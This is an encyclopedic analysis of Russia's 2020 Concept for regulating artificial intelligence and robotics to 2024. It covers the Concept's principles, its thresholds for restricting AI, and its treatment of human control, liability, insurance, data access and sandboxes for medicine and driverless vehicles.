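# Russia's 2020 Concept for Regulating Artificial Intelligence and Robotics to 2024

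## Where the Concept came from and the principles it set

The Concept for the Development of Regulation of Relations in the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Technologies until 2024 (the Concept) is a Russian government policy document on how the country's law should adapt to artificial intelligence (AI) and robots. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed the order approving it, No. 2129-r, on 19 August 2020, and it ran until 31 December 2024. Its first aim was to help the technology spread. Ministries were to find the rules that hindered AI, in fields from medicine to space flight, and to propose restrictions only where the risk of harm was high. The government left several of the hardest questions for later, including who pays when an autonomous machine injures someone.

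### Legal force and structure

The Russian government published the order and the Concept together as *Концепция развития регулирования отношений в сфере технологий искусственного интеллекта и робототехники* (2020), a seventeen-page document. The order has three points. The first approved the Concept. The second required federal ministries and agencies, as well as Roscosmos, the state corporation that runs the space programme, to follow the Concept when making policy and writing rules in their own fields. The third gave these bodies three months to send the Ministry of Economic Development their proposals for carrying out the Concept within "Digital Economy", an existing national programme.

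All of this concerns officials, so a company could not breach the Concept and a citizen could not sue under it. The order also did not apply to parliament, which would have to pass any change to a federal law, or to the Bank of Russia, which regulates the financial market, although the Concept has a chapter on finance.

Part I of the Concept sets out the aims, principles and general approach to regulation. Part II covers matters common to all industries under thirteen headings, including liability, data, insurance and technical standards. Part III covers health care, public administration, transport, construction, smart cities, finance, space and industry in turn. Part IV deals very briefly with financial support. Under Part V, on implementation, ministries were to use the Concept as a reference point when drafting laws and strategies, and to work its measures into existing federal projects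 or a plan of priority amendments. It has no timetable of bills and assigns no task to a named ministry, and the only deadline for the new laws is 2024.

### Origins

The Concept's 2024 end date matches a deadline in a higher-ranking document. In October 2019 President Vladimir Putin approved the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence to 2030 (the National Strategy). His decree, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), required the legal conditions for the strategy to be in place by 2024. It also contains a warning that too much regulation could considerably slow the technology down.

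The Concept takes its definition of AI from the National Strategy, which defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions, including self-learning and finding answers without a predetermined algorithm. On specific tasks, the results must be at least comparable to those of human intellectual work. The solutions include software, computing infrastructure and procedures for handling data.

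CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia*, a newsletter from an American research organisation, reported in July 2020 that Russian lawyers disagreed about this wording. Ilya Durnitsyn, a corporate lawyer, thought it too broad to be technically useful, because in the nineteenth century even a machine that did simple counting passed for an imitation of human cognition. Irina Shurmina and Ksenia Danshina of the law firm CMS thought it captured what was distinctive about AI, above all the capacity to learn. The Concept used the definition but advised against putting any single definition into legislation for all industries before 2024, because different industries might need different ones.

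Private attempts to write rules for robots began before the National Strategy. *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025) traces them to late 2016, when Dmitry Grishin, a co-founder of the internet company Mail.ru, and the firm Grishin Robotics proposed a bill on "smart robots". A year later the research centre Robopravo published a Model Convention on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence in its November bulletin, *Информационный бюллетень новостей и публикаций о регулировании робототехники и искусственного интеллекта* (2017). Neither text became law, and according to Neznamov and colleagues both were meant to start a discussion. In 2018 the law firm Dentons produced a study of the whole problem for the Skolkovo Foundation, which runs a state-backed technology centre near Moscow.

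Skolkovo was also one of the three drafters of the Concept. The others were the Ministry of Economic Development and Sberbank, the country's largest bank and a major developer of AI, according to a Kommersant report of 21 July 2020 summarised by CNA. Sberbank therefore helped write the policy for future AI rules that would govern it. The Concept itself calls for developers to take an active part in preparing AI legislation. Some of the best-informed commentary on the Concept comes from people with ties to its drafters. Andrey Neznamov was a Sberbank executive in 2020, and three Sberbank employees wrote the 2025 article.

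### The sandbox law

While the draft was under review, parliament passed Law 258-FZ, which introduced the Concept's main instrument, the experimental legal regime, across the country. Such a regime, also called a regulatory sandbox, exempts named participants from specified legal rules for a limited time so that they can test a technology under supervision. Putin signed the law on 31 July 2020, nineteen days before Mishustin signed the Concept. It took effect on 28 January 2021, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Russia Adopts Law on Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020).

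The Russian Federation's law *Об экспериментальных правовых режимах в сфере цифровых инноваций в Российской Федерации* (2020) lets developers propose a regime in which certain rules do not apply to them. For example, a developer of driverless lorries could propose that its vehicles be exempt, on a particular road, from a rule requiring a driver behind the wheel. The developer has to show that existing rules make the innovation impossible or much harder, assess the risks to life, health, property and state security, and propose ways to reduce them. The government then approves a programme of special rules for up to three years, which can be extended. The Bank of Russia approves programmes for the financial market. A programme can override a provision of a federal law only if that federal law expressly permits it, so the 2020 law could do little until parliament had amended other statutes.

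Moscow already had its own sandbox, a five-year AI experiment that began on 1 July 2020 under a separate law of that April, No. 123-FZ. In *Results of 2020* (2020), a review of the year by the Moscow technology news site ICT.Moscow, Neznamov described the city's model as territorial and the federal one as organised by industry, and wanted as many sandboxes of both kinds as possible.

Law 258-FZ does not allow special rules for activities that carry a high risk of damage to the vital interests of individuals, society or the state. This exclusion fits poorly with the Concept, which lists medical robots and systems with both civilian and military uses among the good candidates for sandboxes. Before admitting a surgical robot to a sandbox, officials would have to decide that it was not high-risk, and neither text contains a method for deciding this.

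### The ten principles

The Concept sets out ten principles of regulation. The first is "stimulation as the basis of regulation", under which encouraging AI and robotics was to be the "main vector" of regulation until 2024.

The next principle is a risk-based approach, under which regulators should restrict a use of AI according to the size and likelihood of the possible harm, weighed against the expected benefit. The Concept provides no scale for measuring harm, likelihood or benefit, and no rule for comparing a benefit to one group with a harm to another. It does specify that a product should not be restricted merely because it uses AI.

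Where rules are necessary, the Concept favours self-regulation, in which an industry makes and enforces its own rules, and co-regulation, in which it does so together with the state. These approaches include codes of ethics and technical standards.

Under the human-centred principle, the final goal of developing AI is to protect the rights and freedoms that Russian and international law guarantee, and to raise people's welfare. Mishustin emphasised this goal when he announced the Concept to the government. ICT.Moscow's *Concept for the regulation of Artificial Intelligence and robotics until 2024* (2020) quoted him as saying that all AI and robotics had to be safe for people and improve their lives. A related principle requires a balance between the interests of developers, consumers and others, and limits on what each is responsible for when something goes wrong.

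Technological sovereignty means keeping Russia sufficiently independent in AI, in line with the state's policy of replacing imports. This is in tension with other parts of the Concept, in which the government wanted to integrate Russia into the international AI market and spare developers the cost of building separate products for the domestic and export markets. The competition principle promises equal access to sandboxes, state support and public data for all, including small and medium-sized firms. In practice, however, Law 258-FZ bars foreign companies from proposing a sandbox, as well as Russian companies in which offshore entities hold at least half the capital.

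The other three principles require assessments. Scientists should study the effects of AI on every part of life. Officials drafting a law should estimate its social and economic consequences and look at what has worked and failed abroad. The last principle requires a reasoned assessment of the risks to human life and health, defence and state security, along with measures to reduce them.

The Concept's ten principles do not include transparency, although the National Strategy had made it a basic principle that people should be able to understand how an AI system reaches its results. The Concept instead lists the difficulty of explaining some systems' decisions among the problems without a clear solution. It also sets out five ethical norms: the priority of human well-being and safety, a ban on systems harming people on their own initiative, human control, compliance with the law by design,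 and a ban on unlawful manipulation of behaviour.

### Two thresholds for restriction

The Concept contains two different tests, a few paragraphs apart, for when the state may restrict AI. Under the risk principle, restrictions are justified where a use carries an objectively high risk of harm to the people involved, to human rights, or to the interests of society and the state. The chapter on general approaches sets a much narrower test, under which regulation should not limit the development and operation of AI except where there is a high risk to the life and health of citizens. A separate sentence bars uses that pose a clear threat to defence and state security.

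A welfare office might use a model to score benefit claims for likely fraud. If the model learned from old case files in which inspectors mostly investigated one ethnic minority, it might send that minority's claims to the back of the queue. This would be discrimination, so under the wide test a ministry could ban the system or impose conditions on it. It could do neither under the narrow test, because a late payment does not normally put anyone's life or health at high risk, and it does not affect the country's defence. An official could argue that poverty damages health, but that is a strained way to address unequal treatment.

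The same gap exists for invasions of privacy, unfair refusals of credit and most purely financial losses. It also affects the weighing of costs and benefits. The passage on how to weigh them refers to harm to the values just named, which are life, health, defence and security, so a literal reading would leave out discrimination.

The chapter on public administration fills part of the gap. In it, the government asked for a procedure to review decisions made with the help of AI and a way to assess AI's effects on basic rights, including protection from discrimination. Those safeguards would help the claimants, but they are hard to reconcile with the narrow test, since a duty to review decisions limits how an office may operate its system. They also apply only to the state, so they would not cover a private employer that screened job applicants with an equally biased model.

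The narrow test covers regulatory limits in general, so the wording does not support reconciling the two tests by applying the narrow one to outright bans and the wide one to milder measures. A court would not have settled the matter, because the Concept gave nobody a right to enforce. Each ministry could pick the test that suited it. Because promotion was the leading principle, the text gave more support to a company resisting a new rule than to those who wanted the rule.

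### Early reactions

The first two published criticisms appeared in Kommersant's report on the draft, a month before the government approved the final version. Ivan Begtin, head of the non-profit organisation Information Culture, said that Russia was behind in regulating AI because it had no national strategy for working with data. His objection was substantial, since machine learning depends on data and the state holds a great deal of it. The final Concept includes proposals to open up more state data, but they fall short of the strategy Begtin wanted. Sergey Vikharev, who led the technology practice of the consultancy KPMG in Russia, stressed looser rules as a way to help start-ups and medium-sized firms grow. The Concept's competition principle partly addresses this, at least on paper.

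In December 2020 Neznamov told ICT.Moscow that almost no other country had such a detailed concept for regulating AI. The Concept does cover an unusual number of industries for its date. It gives detail about where the obstacles lie, but many of its chapters only call for further work on what should replace them.

Yulia Kharitonova (Харитонова), a law professor at Moscow State University, argued in a July 2024 article, *Принципы разработки технологий искусственного интеллекта и их правовое закрепление в России*, that it was still premature to write principles for AI into statute. She was discussing the principles in the National Strategy and in a voluntary code of ethics that Russian companies adopted in 2021. Neither courts nor agencies had yet worked out what such principles meant in practice. She wanted technical standards first, because the state could certify software against them and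 penalise firms that broke them. The Concept is largely consistent with her position, because it kept its principles in guidance for officials and gave standards a large role.

The government's stated reason for stopping short of firm rules was that regulation should balance the interests of individuals, society, the state, developers and their customers, and views on that balance differed substantially. It therefore left the most disputed questions open and hoped that the Concept would bring the parties closer together over the following years. This is a reasonable argument for delay on liability or copyright, where no country had a settled answer in 2020. It is weaker for the two thresholds. The government listed the proper limits of regulation among the unsolved problems, but then stated both thresholds as if the question were settled.

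## Human control, safety and liability for harm

The Concept says AI poses legal difficulties because AI systems act with some autonomy and cannot directly perceive ethical and legal norms. People therefore have to build the norms into a system beforehand, supervise it while it runs, or compensate those it injures.

The Concept also addressed control and safety for a commercial reason. It described public distrust as one of the main obstacles to wider use of AI, and said that growing autonomy, weaker human control and opaque decisions were creating public demand for restrictions.

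### The five ethical norms

The first norm gives human well-being and safety priority, without exception, over every other goal in developing and using AI. The other four norms are weaker than their titles suggest.

The norm on harm is titled as a prohibition, but under its text the state should only limit, "as a general rule", the development, sale and use of systems that can purposefully harm people on their own initiative. The text does not specify the exceptions or mention autonomous weapons, which are an obvious candidate. The word "purposefully" narrows the norm further. It would not cover an accident in which a driverless car mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, because the harm would not be purposeful.

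Human control applies only as far as "the required degree of autonomy" and other circumstances allow. The Concept does not specify who decides how much autonomy a product requires. If the developer decides, a company could design a delivery robot to run without an operator and then argue that this design rules out closer control. A firmer norm would have limited a product's autonomy according to how much control people could keep.

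Under the norm on compliance by design, the use of an AI system should not lead to breaches of the law that the developer knew of in advance. A developer who never checked for breaches would not infringe the norm. The last norm rules out only unlawful manipulation of behaviour, which the law already forbids, so a shopping app could still exploit its customers' impulsiveness by legal means.

### Delegating decisions to AI

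Targeted delegation is the firmest control in the Concept. At least until 2024, the law was to let AI systems make only individually chosen legally significant decisions, meaning those that change someone's rights or duties, such as granting a building permit. Each delegation had to be objectively useful and pose no threat to fundamental rights, defence or state security. Officials were to list the areas where limited use was acceptable and propose amendments to the relevant laws. They could test parts of the policy in sandboxes.

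The Concept usually presumed that AI products should be allowed unless the state had a reason to restrict them. It reversed that presumption for legally significant decisions, requiring a reason to let AI make them. The difference is sensible when the state is deciding, because an applicant who is refused a permit cannot go to a competing supplier.

In public administration, the use of AI in handling citizens' petitions, public services, permits and inspections was unresolved. The government wanted departments to start with uses that involved no critically important decisions. It called for reviews of AI-assisted decisions but did not specify who would carry them out, how quickly, or whether applicants would learn the reasons for the original decision.

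The missing reasons are a serious gap because the Concept accepts that nobody can fully explain some AI decisions. If a system refuses a permit and the reviewing official sees only a low score, the official cannot check the system's reasoning but can decide the application afresh. A useful review procedure would have to give officials the power and time to do that.

In medicine, no statute listed the cases in which an AI system was allowed to make all or part of a decision. The Concept attributed the uncertainty over who was liable for harm to patients to this gap. If the law does not specify whether a doctor may rely on a program's diagnosis, a court will find it hard to decide whether a doctor who did so was careless.

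### Disclosure, the red button and the black box

The Concept's other control measures were only subjects for study. One was disclosure, or letting people know when they are dealing with an AI system, which the government listed among the problems without a clear solution. In the chapter on liability, it added that it "may be relevant" to work out when a system should identify itself if there was a real risk to rights and freedoms, but it did not create a duty to disclose even in those cases.

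The chapter on consumer products discusses two features for AI systems that could cause harm. A "red button" would let a consumer stop the system in a critical situation, and a "black box" would record the facts needed to establish how harm occurred. Officials were to clarify whether, and in which cases, such features were necessary.

A red button, or emergency stop button, helps only a person who notices the danger in time and can reach it. The owner of a robot lawnmower may be able to stop it, but a pedestrian in front of a driverless car cannot. A black box can help after an accident by recording what the sensors detected and how the software responded. Without that record, an injured person may be unable to prove whose error caused the injury.

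The Ministry of Transport later included the black box in a draft law on driverless vehicles, first published in 2021. Tatiana Ivanova (2026), a civil lawyer at the Russian Presidential Academy, describes the draft in *Определение круга субъектов ответственности за вред, причиненный высокоавтоматизированным транспортным средством*. The draft would require every highly automated vehicle, meaning one that can drive itself for all or much of a journey, to carry a recorder and an automatic emergency-call system. A remote dispatcher would have to monitor the vehicle and switch off the autopilot when necessary.

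### Supervision in the smart city

In the chapter on smart cities, the government wanted to reconsider the rules that require a person to take part in decisions about city services. People would set goals and supervise instead of taking part in each action. The chapter covers utilities, parking, traffic management, cameras that record traffic offences, and video surveillance with biometric identification.

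Traffic fines are a simple example. Under the older approach, an officer looks at each photograph and approves each fine. Under the newer one, the system issues the fines while the officer sets its targets and monitors its error rate. If the system misreads one number plate in a thousand and issues 100,000 fines, about 100 drivers are fined by mistake. The officer may consider that rate acceptable and never see any of the 100 cases, so a mistaken fine is corrected only if the driver complains.

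Both approaches satisfy the ethical norm of human control, which is loose enough to include general supervision. The smart-city chapter is harder to reconcile with targeted delegation. The policy called for choosing legally significant decisions, such as fines, for delegation one by one, but the chapter proposes a change of approach across a whole group of services. The chapter also lacks its own procedure for reviewing mistakes. A driver would have to rely on the review mechanism in the chapter on public administration, and that mechanism did not yet exist.

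Biometric surveillance raises the larger concern. The Concept treated the rules that hindered it as barriers to be identified and removed, although a system error could lead the police to stop or detain the wrong person.

### Safety requirements and certification

The government called an adequate level of safety a key condition for introducing AI. It assumed that Russia's general product safety rules already largely covered AI and needed only some refinement. Particular categories of robots and AI systems could have their own requirements, depending on the risk of using them, set by legislation, technical standards or an industry's own rules. The Concept does not define these categories or assign any product to one.

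The Concept is more definite about conformity assessment, which means checking a product against set requirements by testing or certification. Assessment was normally to be voluntary. The state could make it compulsory only in exceptional cases, and never before the relevant standards or other requirements existed. Even then, the state was to choose a less restrictive measure where possible. A compulsory certificate was also supposed to benefit the producer, either by being enough on its own to put the product on the market or by replacing other safety restrictions.

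Making compulsory certification wait for standards is reasonable, because a laboratory cannot test a product against requirements that nobody has written. But the Concept acknowledged that technical rules for AI were only beginning to take shape in 2020. The condition therefore postponed certification for much of the industry, however dangerous a product might be, until the standards were written.

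AI also makes certification more difficult. Unlike a kettle, a household robot that passes a safety test may behave differently a year later because its software has been updated or it has learned from its surroundings. The Concept calls for assessment to take account of changes in behaviour during use and of updates over a product's whole life. It leaves open whether a substantial update should require a new test.

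The government ruled out any additional restrictions on the use of consumer products during the Concept's term. It did so directly after describing the risks: AI systems do not always behave in understandable or predictable ways, some carry out transactions for their owners, others act on the physical world, and all process more personal data. It instead proposed ethical norms written by the producers, honest information about a product's main functions, and voluntary certification. The ban on new restrictions limited what the study of the red button could achieve before 2024. Officials might have presented a compulsory button as a design requirement rather than a restriction on use, but a manufacturer would have had a strong argument against it.

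### The existing rules on liability

The government saw no need for radical change in liability law, because of "the real level of development" of the technology. It did not explain further, but it probably reasoned that every AI system in use in 2020 had an owner, an operator and a manufacturer, so an injured person would always have someone to sue. The Concept accordingly does not propose making AI systems legal persons that could owe compensation.

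Russia's Civil Code already contained three relevant rules. The general rule, in Article 1064, requires whoever causes harm to pay for it unless they prove they were not at fault. This burden of proof helps the victim, but a careful defendant can still escape liability.

Article 1079 imposes no-fault liability for harm caused by "sources of increased danger", which include vehicles. The owner must pay compensation even without having been careless, unless the owner proves that the harm resulted from force majeure, such as an earthquake, or from the victim's own intent. Ivanova argues that driverless vehicles clearly belong in this category because they are hard to control and can do great damage, and finds that other Russian legal scholars agree.

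Article 1095 makes the seller or manufacturer liable without fault for injuries from defective goods, but only if the goods were bought for consumer use. The family of a child injured by a defective home robot could rely on it, but a worker injured by the same model in a factory could not.

The largest gap in these rules concerns AI systems that are neither dangerous machines nor consumer products. For example, a program that values property for a business would usually fall under Article 1064. Its user could avoid liability by showing that they had chosen and checked the program with reasonable care, even if the valuation was badly wrong and the client lost money.

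The Concept's list of options addresses some of these weaknesses. Officials were to consider who should answer for the actions of highly autonomous systems, whether to improve the rules on no-fault liability, and whether insurance or compensation funds could cover the losses. The list also covers criminal and administrative liability, but includes no preferred solution. The debate was still open in 2026, when Andrei Bogustov, a law lecturer in Belarus, published *Тенденции развития деликтного права и модельное законодательство СНГ об искусственном интеллекте*, a paper on whether fundamentally new liability mechanisms are needed.

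### The insurance problem

The Concept developed insurance more fully than the other options, but its reasoning was circular. It argued that without special rules, insurers either could not cover AI systems or charged too much, which slowed the spread of the technology. It therefore proposed deciding when liability insurance should be compulsory, but considered this possible only after Russia had legal and technical rules for AI and a way to collect the statistics insurers use to calculate premiums.

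Insurers price cover using statistics from systems already in use. They can do this for ordinary cars because they have records of millions of journeys and many accidents. They have no such records for a new surgical robot, so they charge a high premium or refuse cover. Fewer hospitals then buy the robot, and insurers still have little data.

Sandboxes could supply the first accident records, but these would mostly cover drones and be of little help in pricing the risk of a medical robot. According to www1.ru's *Правовые нормы для ИИ* (2024), 13 of Russia's 16 sandboxes in September 2024 concerned unmanned aircraft.

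### Law 169-FZ

Parliament made insurance compulsory inside sandboxes before it had resolved the general problem of liability for harm. The State Duma, the lower house, passed the bill requiring this on 19 June 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Bill establishing Digital Innovation and AI in Experimental Legal Regimes*. The resulting Law 169-FZ of 8 July 2024 amended the 2020 sandbox law and took effect on 5 January 2025, five days after the Concept expired.

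The original Law 258-FZ already required whoever caused harm in a sandbox to compensate the victim under civil law, even if the participant had acted lawfully. Zuykov's *AI News Digest* (2024), from a Russian law firm, presents compensation for lawful acts as an important part of the amended law, but the rule predates the amendments. The original law made insurance compulsory only if a sandbox's programme required it.

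Law 169-FZ now requires every programme to contain provisions on liability insurance for the companies and sole traders taking part. The insurance covers harm to other people's life, health or property caused by AI or another technology under test.

The law also requires the regulator to set up an investigative commission when the use of an AI solution in a sandbox causes harm. Under Law 258-FZ, the regulator is the federal body that makes policy for the industry concerned, or the Bank of Russia in finance. According to Zuykov, the commission includes the regulator's representatives and may include outsiders, such as members of business and expert organisations. A ministry could therefore investigate an accident in an industry it is also trying to develop, without any outsiders on the commission.

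The commission examines the nature and extent of the harm and the circumstances, including technical failures and mistakes in developing or introducing the system. It then gives an opinion on whether measures are needed to prevent a recurrence. Under the procedure approved by February 2025, this opinion may be grounds for suspending a participant from the sandbox, according to Garant's *Procedure for the Work of the Commission for Reviewing Cases of Harm* (2025). The Ministry of Economic Development decides whether to suspend.

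The amendments also provide for records of the AI technologies in use and of the people responsible for harm. These records should help a victim find the right defendant. But the duty to pay still depends on the Civil Code, and the published accounts of the commission do not include a power to order compensation.

Petr Battakhov and Julia Ovchinnikova, of the Russian Academy of Sciences, criticised the scheme in *Страхование гражданской ответственности за причинение вреда при внедрении искусственного интеллекта* (2024). They mainly object that the law does not define precisely enough who is liable. Different specialists work on different stages of developing an AI system, and a liability policy works only if it covers whoever turns out to owe the compensation. If a sandbox participant insures itself and a court then holds an outside developer liable, the policy may be of no use to the victim.

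Battakhov and Ovchinnikova also objected that each sandbox's programme, rather than the law, sets the insured event, the sum insured and the payment procedure, so two people with the same injury could have different protection depending on the sandbox involved. Leaving the terms to each programme allows for the very different risks of, for example, a crop-spraying drone and a telemedicine service. A statutory minimum for injuries would have kept most of that flexibility. They also proposed extending the rules to environmental damage, which the law omits.

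### An injured pedestrian

Suppose a company owns a driverless test car whose software fails to recognise a woman walking at dusk. The car breaks her leg, and her treatment and lost wages come to two million roubles.

In the first version of the accident, the company is testing the car in its own yard, outside any sandbox, and the woman is delivering a parcel. Article 1079 makes the company liable as the car's owner. She has to prove that the car hit her and what her losses were, but not what the software error was. The company cannot claim that a software error was force majeure. If an outside firm wrote the software, the company can try to recover the money from that firm, but would need a record of what the system did. The woman's main risk is that the company has no suitable insurance and cannot pay.

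In the second version, the car is on a public road under a sandbox programme. The company is liable on the same basis as in the yard, and it is no defence that the programme allowed the car to drive with nobody at the wheel. If the programme requires insurance cover of 1.5 million roubles, the insurer pays that amount and the company owes the remaining 500,000. The regulator also has to set up a commission, and the company may lose its place in the sandbox. The woman therefore gains a more reliable source of payment and an official investigation.

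The owner is liable first, but it is harder to decide who should ultimately bear the cost. Under the draft vehicle law, as Ivanova describes it, responsibility would pass from the owner to the manufacturer if the cause was a defect in the car or its control system, to the dispatcher if remote supervision was poor, and to the dealer if maintenance was faulty. Ivanova would add software developers and suppliers of digital road infrastructure to this list. She would apply the special scheme only to cars that need no driver, either under certain conditions or anywhere, and keep the ordinary rules for cars in which a person must be ready to take over.

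Ivanova concedes that tracing each accident to its cause would require a lot of data and could delay the use of driverless cars. She therefore suggests two simpler alternatives, which are to make everyone involved in operating the car jointly liable or to create a compensation fund they must all pay into. A fund would pay victims quickly, but careful developers would subsidise careless ones unless contributions rose with a company's accident record. If the owner instead paid the victim first and then recovered the money from whoever made the error, developers would still have an incentive to write safe software. Parliament did not choose between these models in the AI law of July 2026. Pepeliaev Group, a Russian law firm, reported that lawmakers had dropped the bill's detailed allocation of liability.

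## The legal gaps it named and what was done about them

In the Concept, the Russian government observed that countries had no common approach to regulating AI, because several problems had no clear solution. It listed seven:

1. how to balance the protection of personal data against the need for data to train AI
2. what the rules on using AI should cover, and where they should stop
3. when an AI system should identify itself to the people dealing with it
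4. which decisions the law should let AI systems make
5. who is liable for harm
6. what legal status works created with AI should have
7. what to do about systems that rely on probabilities and whose decisions nobody can always fully explain, which the Concept calls the problem of algorithmic transparency

Part II of the Concept sets tasks for most of these problems. Data, liability, delegation and intellectual property each have a chapter, and disclosure has a sentence in the chapter on liability. Algorithmic transparency has no task, so officials did not have to work out when a company should explain a decision, to whom, or in how much detail.

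This was an odd omission for a government worried about public distrust. In *Правовые аспекты использования искусственного интеллекта*, a 2021 report from Moscow's Higher School of Economics, Naumov, Chekhovskaya, Braginets and colleagues traced that distrust to "black box" technology, whose workings people do not understand. They added that Russians who distrust technology often do so because they distrust the authorities.

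Parliament later passed a transparency rule for recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, films or goods a person sees online. According to Neznamov and colleagues, Law 408-FZ of July 2023 requires owners of websites and apps to disclose that they use such a system and publish a document on how it works. The law does not cover a bank's use of AI to refuse a loan.

### Personal data

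Many AI systems learn from personal records, and in 2020 Russian law focused on protecting such records from disclosure. That July, the Ministry of Economic Development drafted an amendment to let AI developers use patients' data without consent. According to CNA, the ministry argued that asking thousands of patients individually was too slow and expensive for developers.

Naumov and colleagues also called personal data law the main barrier to training AI. They noted that a shortage of data increases the risk of bias. If only a few hundred patients at one city hospital agree to share their records, a model trained on them may work badly for everyone else. Some experts therefore wanted the law to allow much larger datasets, which Naumov and colleagues considered debatable. More data would not help if the records reflected unfair decisions.

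The Concept proposed looser rules for anonymised data, meaning personal data processed so that no one can be identified from it without additional information. The government also wanted clearer rules on consent for AI research and training. It would consider when hospitals, banks and others bound by professional secrecy could let outside companies process their information.

Law 123-FZ had already created a five-year experiment in Moscow in April 2020 and amended the federal personal data law. According to Neznamov and colleagues, participants get access to anonymised data and can process it without consent. Products that prove useful are to become compulsory in the city and spread to other regions. Foreign companies cannot take part. Shurmina and Danshina, the CMS lawyers, saw a risk in repeating the experiment in many regions at once, because each might solve the same problems differently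 and make a uniform law harder to write.

A national scheme took much longer. In December 2020, and again in 2021 and 2023, Putin told the government to improve developers' access to data. He signed Law 233-FZ on 8 August 2024, less than five months before the Concept expired, and the scheme did not start until 1 September 2025.

The law firm Denuo's *Russia introduces law on anonymised datasets* (2024) explains the procedure. The Ministry of Digital Development requests specific data from an organisation that holds personal data, such as a mobile phone company. The organisation must anonymise the data under government rules drawn up with the Federal Security Service (FSB) and upload it to a state information system. The ministry then forms datasets, provided that nobody can identify a person from them.

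State and municipal bodies can use the data immediately, but companies must wait a year from the date the data were provided. A company must also be on the register of personal data operators and be controlled by the Russian state or by Russian citizens with no other citizenship. Individual Russians can use the system unless they have a second citizenship or an unspent conviction.

All processing has to take place inside the system, and users may not copy or remove a dataset. A start-up that wanted to forecast demand for buses would have to train its model on the state's platform instead of its own servers. This protects the people in the records, since nobody can recall a leaked copy. But it makes the start-up dependent on the platform's tools and computing power. The start-up would also have to use data at least a year old, while a city transport department could use the same data immediately.

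The ministry seems to have intended the datasets for government planning at least as much as for AI. Its examples of uses included deciding where to build roads and schools, according to an Interfax report that X-Compliance republished as *Минцифры РФ разработало правила формирования наборов обезличенных данных*.

Because of the one-year wait, no company could have used the system before September 2026. ComNews' *В 2029 г. Минцифры предоставит бесплатный софт для обезличивания данных* (2026) shows that the technical side was also unfinished by then. A decree of August 2025 lists five methods of anonymisation. One replaces some details, such as names, with codes. Another, called transformation, merges individual records into groups and keeps only the overall statistics.

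The choice of method affects what a model can learn. Coded records still have one line per person, so a model can learn how age relates to travel habits, but someone who knows a passenger's age, district and profession may be able to find their record. Transformation hides individuals better but discards much of the detail that makes the data useful for training.

Organisations may use their own anonymisation software if the ministry and the FSB have approved it. The ministry is also supposed to supply free software, but under a decree of 28 October 2026 it will supply software for the transformation method only from September 2029. The ministry told ComNews that combining data from different organisations by this method was a new task and that practical experience with it was only beginning to build up. ComNews gives no figures for the datasets collected or the companies using them, so its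 report is better evidence of slow preparation than of the system's usefulness.

Industry was still asking for a freer regime in August 2026, six years after the Concept proposed one. The Big Data Association, whose members include Sber (formerly Sberbank), Yandex and VK, wanted Russian companies to be allowed to develop AI with people's data without their consent, as long as those people could not be identified (Sostav, *ИТ-компании предложили смягчить правила использования данных для обучения ИИ*, 2026). According to the radio station Govorit Moskva, the association complained that the law treats every mathematical transformation of personal data as anonymisation and has no separate category for AI technologies.

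The association's condition would be hard to meet. Mikhail Timaev of IT Task told ComNews that anonymisation reduces the risk of exposure but cannot rule it out. The proposal would also help the association's members first, since large technology groups already hold most of the data. Smaller developers would benefit more from another part of the request, a "trusted intermediary" that would store anonymised data and give others access.

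The government had similar ideas. In October 2026 Maxim Kolesnikov, first deputy minister of economic development, said that many companies were already anonymising and reselling data in a legal "grey zone", and he proposed data exchanges and licences for trusted anonymisers (Tatyana Samusenko, *Колесников: Компании смогут получать лицензии на обезличивание данных*, 2026). Law 233-FZ had therefore given the state a way to collect data but had not settled how companies could trade it.

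### Medicine

Developers of medical AI gain little from Law 233-FZ, because the ministry is not allowed to create datasets from people's health data. These developers depend on separate rules, which had many gaps in 2020.

A company with a program that looked for tumours in lung scans could not be sure whether the program counted as a medical device, which requires state registration. The same doubt applied to health apps and chatbots. Registration was slow and did not allow for the regular updates that software needs. The company also lacked labelled data, such as scans on which a doctor had marked each tumour. Hospitals had no adequate legal basis for giving anonymised records to developers, and no set procedure for the transfer.

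The Ministry of Health addressed the question of status six weeks before the Concept appeared, when its Order 686n of 7 July 2020 introduced a classification of software that counts as a medical device. In November the government approved rules for registering AI systems used in health care, and the ministry adapted its requirements for technical manuals to software. By mid-2025 Russia also had 12 national standards for AI in clinical medicine, according to Neznamov and colleagues.

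It is less clear that registration became faster. Neznamov and colleagues give a limit of 50 working days, but the May 2019 order they cite predates the Concept's complaint about delays. The limit also excludes clinical testing, so the whole process can take much longer.

In December 2020, the government decided that the federal health information system should store anonymised datasets for machine learning and support their labelling. This gave developers a possible source of data that did not depend on a deal with each hospital. Specialists still have to label the scans. Neznamov and colleagues describe what the system should provide but do not report how many usable datasets it holds.

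### Driverless vehicles

The usual scale of vehicle automation comes from SAE International, an engineering association, and runs from 0 to 5. At level 0 a person does all the driving. At levels 1 and 2 the car helps with steering, speed or both while the driver watches the road. A level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. At level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over, as long as the car stays within set limits, such as a mapped district in good weather. A level 5 car could drive itself anywhere.

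In 2020 Russia had no procedure for admitting vehicles at automation levels 4 and 5 to public roads. The government wanted to create one, drop unnecessary certification tests, and allow trials with a remote operator or with the test driver in the passenger seat. It also planned to write rules for commercial services and eventually move driverless vehicles from experiments to permanent use. The Concept has similar plans for drones, trains, ships and farm machinery.

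Some testing was already moving abroad because of the gap. In August 2020 ICT.Moscow reported that Russia had postponed trials without a driver until 2021. Yandex had meanwhile begun testing in Michigan, where the law allowed a car to run with nobody at the wheel.

In July 2021 parliament passed Law 331-FZ, which amended other statutes to accommodate the sandbox law. In 2022 the government set up three road sandboxes, whose terms Neznamov and colleagues describe.

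The government approved Yandex's sandbox in March 2022. The company can test cars in parts of Moscow, the technology town of Innopolis and the Sirius federal territory with a test driver in one of the front seats. It can run empty cars only at Skolkovo and Innopolis, under the control of a remote operator.

The three-year freight sandbox followed in October 2022. It covers the M-11 motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg, the M-12 and the Central Ring Road. The participants include the lorry maker KAMAZ and the retailers Magnit and X5, and the state company Avtodor runs the infrastructure. Motorways are a sensible place to start because they have no pedestrian crossings and lorries repeat the same route, but for the same reasons, success there would be weak evidence that a vehicle could handle city streets. In December the government added a sandbox for transport services using highly automated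 vehicles in several regions.

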